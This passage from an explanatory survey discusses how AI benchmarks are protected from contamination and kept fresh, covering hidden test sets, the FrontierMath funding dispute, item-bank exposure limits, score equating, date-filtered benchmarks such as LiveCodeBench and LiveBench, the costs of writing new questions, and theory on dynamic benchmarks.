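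Their method relies on how the Transformer works, the design behind most current language models. As a Transformer reads a question, each of its *L* layers stores two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. To start answering, the model needs only these stored numbers and *h*, the state of the last token just before the final layer. Ordinary training, by contrast, needs the tokens themselves. For each question with answer *Y*, the test's authors would therefore publish

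(*K* and *V* for every token in layers 1 to *L*; *h*; *Y*).

The answer stays in plain text, on the reasoning that a model can't learn much from an answer without the question. To test a different model, an evaluator would translate the numbers from the format of the "anchor" model that produced them.

Al-Lawati and colleagues support the proposal with results from related techniques and acknowledge several limits. Attackers can recover the text from the stored numbers in some older Transformer designs, though this is harder with newer ones. The method works only with Transformers. It also suits single questions much better than conversations or agent tasks, in which the next input depends on what the model just did. Storing 100,000 tokens for Llama 2 7B takes 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes after heavy compression, whereas the plain text would take less than one megabyte.

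Two of the requirements are also in tension. If a model treats the published numbers as it would treat the question, an evaluator should usually be able to recover the question by adding the instruction "Repeat the question above". A developer could also keep the published numbers fixed and train the model to produce the answer that follows them. Both would take deliberate effort, so the method should still protect a test from crawlers. But encryption already does that, with a far smaller file and for any type of model.

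### What outsiders cannot check

When a test is hidden, readers can't fully check its answer key. In one part of M-GATE, a test from the language-services company RWS, models judge whether sentences in 30 languages are grammatical. RWS has released only a few of the sentences. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score may be low because models are poor at grammar or because some of the answers are debatable. Linguists cross-checked the items, but Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that some judgments in Quechua and Guarani may be contested. If the test were public, a Guarani teacher could read the sentences and point out the doubtful ones.

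Errors can last longer in a hidden test because corrections depend almost entirely on its owner. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not release its major correction until June 2026, and it has published only 12 of the 338 remaining problems. Publishing a test gives outsiders the chance to find faults, but it does not guarantee quick repairs. Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified stayed in use for more than a year although anyone could read them.

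An owner can also change a hidden test without anyone noticing. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, guards against this with a hash, a short string computed from its 1,200 hidden items that would change if the items did. If the makers publish the items later, anyone can recompute the hash to check that nobody swapped the questions, but this doesn't show whether the answers were right.

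Secrecy also lets the owner control who gets a score. Anyone can run MedPhysBench's practice questions, but a developer who wants a score on the hidden ones has to ask the makers to run them. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that private testing limits how often developers can test and creates costs that disadvantage open-source contributors. Wohnig and colleagues write that such tests "shift epistemic authority to the curator", who alone controls access, updates and scoring.

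Their alternative, PeerBench, is a prototype of a testing system run by many groups. Any genuine team could enter a model by paying for the computing. Question writers would publish hashes of their questions in advance and later reveal a random selection for others to check. This would spread authority more widely, but more people would see the questions before the test and could leak them.

### Who owned FrontierMath

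The best-known dispute about a private test began on December 20, 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 percent of FrontierMath. Other models had solved less than 2 percent, as Fortune (2025) reported. On the same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the test complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's funding. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not to email about the problems. Epoch AI had told some of them that an AI developer was funding the work, but had not named the company or disclosed that the company could see many of the problems.

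Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in a reply to the post, writing that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder until around the time of the o3 announcement and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Besiroglu also mentioned a separate set that OpenAI had not seen. But a commenter quoted Epoch AI's lead mathematician as saying this set was still in development and Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25 percent score. The mathematician personally believed the score was legitimate.

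Epoch AI gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI was still finalizing and for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI also said the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

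A promise not to train on the problems does not rule out other uses. Commenters on the original post pointed out that OpenAI could run the test on many experimental models and keep whatever changes helped. Its competitors could not do this, because they would get at most an occasional score from Epoch AI. Part of the worry is adaptive overfitting, but even if every score stayed accurate, OpenAI would have a research tool that its competitors lacked.

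There is little sign that access inflated OpenAI's results. Among the harder Tier 4 problems, GPT-5 Pro did better on those OpenAI could not see. But few people could have known this in January 2025, when the only evidence for the o3 score came from OpenAI, which owned the test. The harm came mostly from the failure to disclose the arrangement, and Epoch AI could have avoided much of it by telling contributors and readers about OpenAI's role from the start.

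The expense of making the test helps explain the arrangement. One commenter estimated from job advertisements that it cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders before partnering with OpenAI. A company that builds models has more reason than most to pay for a difficult test, but it also has more to gain from seeing the questions.

### Private questions, public design

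Truong and colleagues argue that test owners should hide the questions but publish almost everything about why the test deserves trust. They divide a benchmark into content and design. The content includes the questions, the answer key and the rules for turning answers into a score. The design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They compare five tests:

| Test | Questions | What the public can see | Main weakness |
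|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college entrance exam | Hidden while in use | Test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Made for people, who cannot copy a whole test into memory |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Hidden, often even afterward | Procedures, error measures and detailed reports | Limited detail about specific tasks |
| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Hidden | General methods and broad subject areas | Scale AI also supplies training data |
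| HELM, from Stanford | Public, apart from some medical items | Nearly everything, including all model outputs | Easy to contaminate |
| Chatbot Arena | New ones from visitors | Ranking method and logs | Companies can choose which versions to publish |

Companies submit their face recognition software to NIST, which tests it on its own images without releasing them. Most testers of language models lack this advantage. NIST also sells no face recognition products. Scale AI keeps its questions private too, but it sells training data that may resemble its tests, which could help its clients even if no question leaks.

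Economic theory also gives secrecy some support. Truong and colleagues cite work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on employers who reward several kinds of performance. Suppose an employer announces two possible ways of weighting them but not which one will count. A worker who dislikes risk then has reason to work on everything instead of concentrating on whatever pays best. If the worker also knows more than the employer about which tasks come easily, hidden weights can produce better results than any open scheme. Similarly, a developer that does not know which questions will count has more reason to improve its model generally. But Truong and colleagues note that openness can be better when people respond to a known target by actually improving, as when a developer prepares for a mathematics test by teaching its model mathematics.

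Truong and colleagues' division between content and design is less clear for scoring rules. They count these as content, which should be private, but elsewhere list scoring criteria among the things that need to be transparent. This matters because many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified were in the automatic checks, which rejected good solutions. If the questions and checks had both been secret, outsiders could not have told a bad test from a weak model. Chatbot Arena does not fit the division well either. Truong and colleagues call its prompts highly private but also say that its operators release them all. The Arena relies on new questions rather than secret ones for protection.

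### Where secrecy and item-level release conflict

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* seems to argue for the opposite policy, since it calls for evaluators to publish each question along with every model's response and score. One of its examples shows why a public description of a test's design is not enough. The example uses 1,000 short puzzles from a test called bAbI, which are meant to measure simple deduction, such as working out which animal a character fears. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, one group contained only puzzles with the answer "sheep", another almost only "wolf", and the third almost only "mouse" or "cat".

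If the puzzles measured only deduction, we would not expect them to group by animal. Some models may have tended to answer "wolf", perhaps because wolves are frightening. Neither the test's stated purpose nor its total scores revealed this pattern. If the test had been hidden, an outsider who had only its public design would have missed it.

The two proposals conflict less than they appear to. The proposal for item-level release allows hidden test sets, access for approved researchers, and publication after a fixed delay. Truong and colleagues want owners to publish validity studies, which need item-level data. Both proposals could accommodate full publication of questions that the owner no longer uses.

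For questions still in use, one compromise is to publish which anonymous items each model passed. Researchers could then find items that strong models fail and weak ones pass, without seeing the questions. This is safe only if developers cannot choose the answers they submit. On a true-or-false test with a thousand items, a developer who sees only total scores and changes one answer at a time needs about a thousand submissions to work out the answer key. A single submission is enough if the results are published item by item. Publishing the models' full responses is even riskier, because a response often restates the question.

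The conflict is therefore limited to the text of questions still in use and any responses that reveal it. Anonymous results could have shown that the bAbI puzzles formed three groups, but someone had to see the answers to learn what each group had in common. Approved outside researchers could do this under a confidentiality agreement, as long as the owner discloses who they are and who pays them. Everyone else would have to wait until the owner retires the questions, which is practical only if there are new ones to replace them.

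## Replacing used questions with new ones

A test can survive leaks if its owner replaces the leaked questions quickly enough, just as a fishery lasts as long as new fish replace those that people catch. Unlike a fish stock, a test does not replenish itself, so someone has to write or collect every new question.

Suppose a testing group keeps a bank of 600 items, uses 100 of them each month and retires each item after three uses. The bank holds 1,800 uses, so without new items it would be empty after 18 months. To keep it full, the group needs about 33 new items a month. In general, a test that uses *u* items a month, each good for *r* uses, needs *u*/*r* new ones, and if an item costs *c*, the monthly bill is *cu*/*r*. With invented prices, the bill changes as follows:

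| Uses per item | Price per item | New items a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $300 | 33 | $10,000 |
| 1 | $300 | 100 | $30,000 |
| 3 | $900 | 33 | $30,000 |
| 1 | $900 | 100 | $90,000 |

If the group in the last row had only $10,000 a month, it could buy 11 items for its monthly test instead of 100. For a model that solves 60 percent of such problems, the typical error of a score would rise from about 5 percentage points to about 15.

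A bigger bank takes longer to run out, but keeping it full takes just as many new items, because the formula does not include the bank's size. This changes if items also leak while nobody is using them, as public ones do. If 5 percent of the items leak each month and the group discards those, an average item lasts about 12 months instead of 18, and the group needs 50 new ones a month. Doubling the bank to 1,200 would raise that to about 71, because more items would leak before they had been used three times. Stockpiling public items is therefore wasteful, though it makes sense for hidden ones.

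Esposito and Zhang describe the same process for validity as a whole. Next period's validity is (1 − δ)*B* + *A*, where *B* is validity now, δ is the share lost each period and *A* is what new items add. If δ and *A* stay constant, validity settles at *A*/δ. But they assume δ rises as AI models improve and as items become more exposed, so a benchmark's maker has to keep increasing *A* to hold validity steady.

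### Item banks and exposure limits

Organizations that test people faced this problem decades earlier. An exam that everyone takes on the same morning can use new questions each time, but one offered year-round has to reuse them. These organizations therefore keep banks of questions, called item banks, and estimate each question's difficulty from earlier test takers' answers. They try out new questions by mixing them, unscored, into live tests.

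Many computerized tests are also adaptive, which means that the program chooses each question to suit the person's estimated ability. This makes the test shorter, but the program keeps returning to the most informative items, which wear out while others go unused. In 1985, the US Navy researchers James Sympson and Rebecca Hetter proposed a way to limit how often an item appears:

1. Set the largest share of test takers who may see any one item, for example 20 percent.
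2. Give every item a probability *K* of appearing when the program selects it. At first, *K* is 1.
3. Simulate the test with thousands of imaginary test takers. If an item fails its random draw, the program sets it aside for that person and selects the next best one.
4. For each item, find the share *S* of test takers for whom the program selected it. If *S* is above the limit, set *K* to the limit divided by *S*. Otherwise, set it to 1.
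5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no item goes much above the limit, then use the final values of *K* in the real test.

For example, an item that the program selects for 80 percent of people gets a *K* of 0.25, so only 20 percent see it. The simulation has to run several times because holding back one popular item makes the program select others more often. The test loses some precision because people sometimes get a second-best question.

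The limit applies only to the average test taker. A very hard item might appear in 20 percent of all tests but in nearly every test that a top scorer takes. AI testers would often face this problem, because they mostly want to compare the strongest models, which requires the same few hard items.

A small group can also collect a large share of a question bank. In 1993, the Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced a computerized adaptive version of the GRE, the graduate school admission exam. In late 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent about twenty employees to take it and write down the questions they remembered. Kaplan showed ETS the results as evidence that test takers could memorize questions and pass them on. ETS briefly suspended the computerized test, offered it on fewer days and sued Kaplan.

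The bank was vulnerable because a small group of people could see most of it. If each of 20 people sees 60 items chosen at random from a bank of 600, together they see about 88 percent of it. They would forget many of the items, but an adaptive test also shows the group the most useful ones repeatedly.

AI developers need even fewer attempts, because a company can store every question its model receives. If it tests ten models, each on 100 random items from the bank of 600, it will have about 84 percent of the bank. An AI tester should therefore limit how much of the bank each developer sees, not just how often each item appears. Giving all of a developer's models the same 100 items would do this, but would also make it easier to tune a model to those items.

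### Putting old and new scores on one scale

Once the questions change, a higher score may only mean that the new ones are easier. *Equating* corrects for this. A common method is to include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both versions of a test.

Suppose a group tests some models in January, and they average 62 percent on the anchor items and 60 percent on the rest. The models it tests in June average 66 percent on the same anchor items but 58 percent on the new ones. The anchor scores suggest that June's models are 4 points better, yet they scored 2 points lower on the new items. Those items must be about 6 points harder, so the group adds 6 points to the 58 percent and reports 64 percent.

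This works only if the anchor items remain valid, and those are the items the group reuses. If June's models had merely memorized some of the anchor items, the new items would really be 2 points harder and the correct figure would be 60. Contamination of the anchor would then have distorted the scores on new questions that no model had seen.

Unlike a person's skill, an old model's skill stays the same, so AI testers can give it both versions of a test to compare their difficulty. Scale AI's researchers did this for their new school mathematics problems, using two models older than GSM8k. The method works as long as the old model is still available and its scores are not close to zero or 100 percent. It is less suitable for questions about recent events, which are harder for an old model for reasons unrelated to skill.

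### Questions newer than the model

New questions are easiest to get when somebody has already written them for another purpose. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and recorded the date of each contest. Testers score a model only on problems published after its training data ends.

Some scores dropped sharply on newer problems. One DeepSeek model solved about 60 percent of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek's models came out. Codestral fell from 36.5 percent on problems published up to January 2024 to 28.3 percent on later ones. Harder contests are unlikely to explain DeepSeek's drop, because other models, such as GPT-4-Turbo, showed no drastic change over the same months. The models' scores on AtCoder problems also stayed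 fairly stable, so the contamination seems to have come mainly from LeetCode.

Scores can drop after the cutoff date even without contamination. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five leading models forecasting questions whose answers became known only after each model's training data ended. No model could have memorized the answers, yet four of the five did better on the earlier questions, by enough to fail the usual contamination check, because their knowledge was more up to date for events soon after the cutoff. They also prove that a tester cannot distinguish memorized answers from this legitimate advantage using scores alone, however many questions the test includes.

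Separating the effect of earlier exposure to problems from changes in their difficulty requires an outside comparison. For LiveCodeBench, Zhang and Stadie compared two older models with newer ones whose training data ran into 2025, which should cancel out changes in difficulty. GPT-4o's relative score fell by 9.0 points at its own cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model showed a statistically significant drop at any other date tested. This is good evidence that both had benefited from older problems, though by much less than the DeepSeek model's sharp drop might suggest.

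LiveCodeBench has since stopped adding new problems. Its sixth release has 1,055 problems, the latest from April 2025, and was still the newest release in July 2026, according to the website systems-analysis.ru. GPT-5.5's training data ends in December 2025, so all the problems predate that cutoff. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it is saturated. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page, the ten best models scored between 87.9 and 90.5 percent as of September 2026. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents.

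In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) turned to harder sources of problems, including the international olympiad for school students and the main university contest, and planned to keep adding more. But contest organizers write problems for people, so this free supply will lose its value for comparing the best models once those models can solve almost all of it.

### LiveBench and SWE-rebench

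*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) sets out a regular schedule for replacing questions. The test has about 1,000 questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and language, many of them based on recent contests, news articles and research papers. Each monthly update is meant to replace a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that the whole test is replaced in about six months. White and colleagues keep new questions unpublished for a month.

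Replacing a sixth of 1,000 questions each month requires about 167 new ones. The first update added 90 and the second replaced 132, so replacement was slightly behind schedule from the start. To keep the rankings comparable, the operators also have to run up to 50 models on about 200 questions each month.

LiveBench was still in use in 2026, when *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* collected results for 58 models on 21 LiveBench datasets, compared with 18 tasks at the start. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page describes periodic releases that each have a fixed set of tasks, so scores are directly comparable only within a release. For example, if a new release replaces the easiest sixth of the questions, and a model that got 90 percent on those gets 40 percent on their replacements, its total drops by about 8 points although the model has not changed.

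SWE-rebench does something similar for software repair, using an automated system that keeps collecting new tasks from public projects. The slowest part of building such a test is getting each project to run. In SWE-bench-Live, a related benchmark, an AI agent does this by reading the project's documentation and trying commands until they work. In their survey of research up to May 2026, Jiang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are hard to sustain because repeated manual work costs too much and good tasks are hard to guarantee with automated systems. The difficulty of guaranteeing good tasks is a serious weakness, since many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro went unnoticed at first. Jiang and colleagues recommend dynamic benchmarks for judging the newest models and fixed ones for comparing methods under stable conditions.

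### Competitions and daily tests

A competition avoids much of the need for equating because all entrants face the same new problems at about the same time. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that the field should treat competitions as a renewable source of tests. They would count a test as leaked once anyone has posted it online or sent it to a model over a network. Under that rule, each item can be used only once, which triples the number of new items needed in the 600-item example.

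The paper's authors all worked at Kaggle, but they openly describe problems with its contests. In a contest to detect artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organizers had processed the files in order of the correct answer, so entrants could predict the answers from the files' timestamps. In an earthquake prediction contest, some teams found a research paper that described the test data and included a graph of it. Old competitions are also poor tests for new models, because every major language model that Sculley and colleagues tried had detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test sets.

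Questions about the future are even better protected, because nobody knows the answers when the models respond. ForecastBench collects such predictions, and Zhang and Stadie used its archive of real-time forecasts as a comparison that no leak could have affected. However, testers have to wait for the events before they can score the models.

Daily testing may not involve any new questions. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) gives leading models the same hundred or so everyday tasks each day, at a total cost of less than $50. Over two weeks in August 2026, the models' scores varied enough from day to day to change the rankings, and the three best models often swapped places. A monthly test with new questions could easily miss these daily changes, and it would be hard to tell a change in the model from a change in the questions. But daily testing uses up items quickly.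 If each of 100 items were good for only three uses, *GardenBench* would need 1,000 new ones a month.

### Questions from templates

A computer program can generate new items at almost no cost, so a benchmark's operators can create a new set whenever they like. LiveBench includes logic puzzles in which a few people stand in a line, each with a different food, nationality and hobby, and the model has to work out who has which. It also includes mathematics problems built from randomly chosen parts, and recent research abstracts with artificial spelling mistakes.

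But many of these items are nearly the same. A puzzle with three people and three attributes has only 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible arrangements, however many names and hobbies the program can choose from. A developer can also use the program, or write a similar one, to produce unlimited practice material. Sculley and colleagues report that teams in past competitions worked out how organizers had generated artificial data. With generated items, the template wears out, and writing a new one takes human effort again.

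The evidence on how quickly that happens is mixed. Training on variants improved Spiesberger and colleagues' model considerably on the reasoning test MuSR, but barely on logic puzzles similar to LiveBench's.

### New dates, old ideas

Questions from other sources can also be less new than their dates suggest. A contest problem from last week may need the same method as one from 2015, and Olmo 3's training data contained close matches for most of the older CodeForces problems. This doesn't matter if the score is used to predict how a model will do on next month's contest, because those problems will resemble old ones too. But the score may be a poor guide to how the model will do on problems that need a new idea. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) makes a similar criticism of LiveCodeBench, whose LeetCode problems often test coding speed or knowledge of standard functions more than deep reasoning.

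### The price of harder questions

When no free source is hard enough, test makers have to pay experts. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. A useful question has to be about as hard as the best models can manage, so replacements become more expensive as models improve.

Their pay data from micro1 fit this assumption but do not prove it. For the hardest work, experts earn 35 to 50 percent more per hour than in their main jobs, but that premium alone would not make a benchmark unaffordable. The hours needed per item and the number of people able to write such items may matter more. Esposito and Zhang argue that ten thousand ordinary experts cannot replace a hundred outstanding ones, because the ordinary experts would mostly write questions that the models can already answer.

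An outside estimate puts the total cost of FrontierMath's 300 commissioned problems at $400,000 to $2 million, or about $1,300 to $6,700 each. At those prices, 33 new items a month would cost between $44,000 and $222,000. Test makers already invest too little because most of the benefit goes to others, and higher prices make that problem worse.

### When new rounds stop helping

Some benchmarks refill themselves with questions that the current model gets wrong. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, prove that progress under this system can stall. Each round in their basic model has three steps:

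1. Developers train a model on the current data.
2. People find the cases that this model gets wrong.
3. These errors join the original data and the errors from earlier rounds, and the next round starts with the mixture.

After the last round, the models from all the rounds vote on each answer. Shirali and colleagues assume that a perfect model is possible, that people find every kind of error, and that each trained model gets at most a share ε of its current data wrong. If the original data are similar enough to the cases people care about, three rounds reduce the vote's error to the order of ε². If ε is 10 percent, that is roughly 1 percent.

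More rounds may not improve on this, because for any number of rounds there are cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8. One reason is that each batch of errors makes up a smaller share of the mixture as later batches are added. After ten rounds with equal shares, a batch accounts for less than 10 percent of the data, so a model could get all of it wrong again and still meet its 10 percent error target. A more complicated scheme with nine rounds reduces the error to the order of ε³, but it has a similar floor.

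The proof shows only that stalling is possible, so Shirali and colleagues also ran simulations, using CIFAR-10 images and a set of sentence pairs. They kept only examples that an earlier model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The average error still leveled off above zero. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports an experiment with human question writers that ended after 20 rounds because the models' performance had begun to level off.

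This result is about whether new data keep improving the models, not whether new questions measure them accurately. So it is not an argument against LiveCodeBench's method, which selects problems by date and does not feed the models' errors back into training.

Shirali and colleagues show that when some examples have wrong labels, the data can fill up with them, because no model can reliably get them right. The same can happen to a test that keeps the items that models fail. Suppose 2 percent of items are faulty when they enter the 600-item bank, and the group retires only the 33 easiest items each month. No model solves the faulty items, so the group never retires them. Their number grows from 12 to 52 in five years, or from 2 percent of the bank to nearly 9 percent. Retiring every item after three uses would keep the share at about 2 percent, and LiveBench's practice of replacing its oldest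 tasks as well as its easiest should also limit the build-up.
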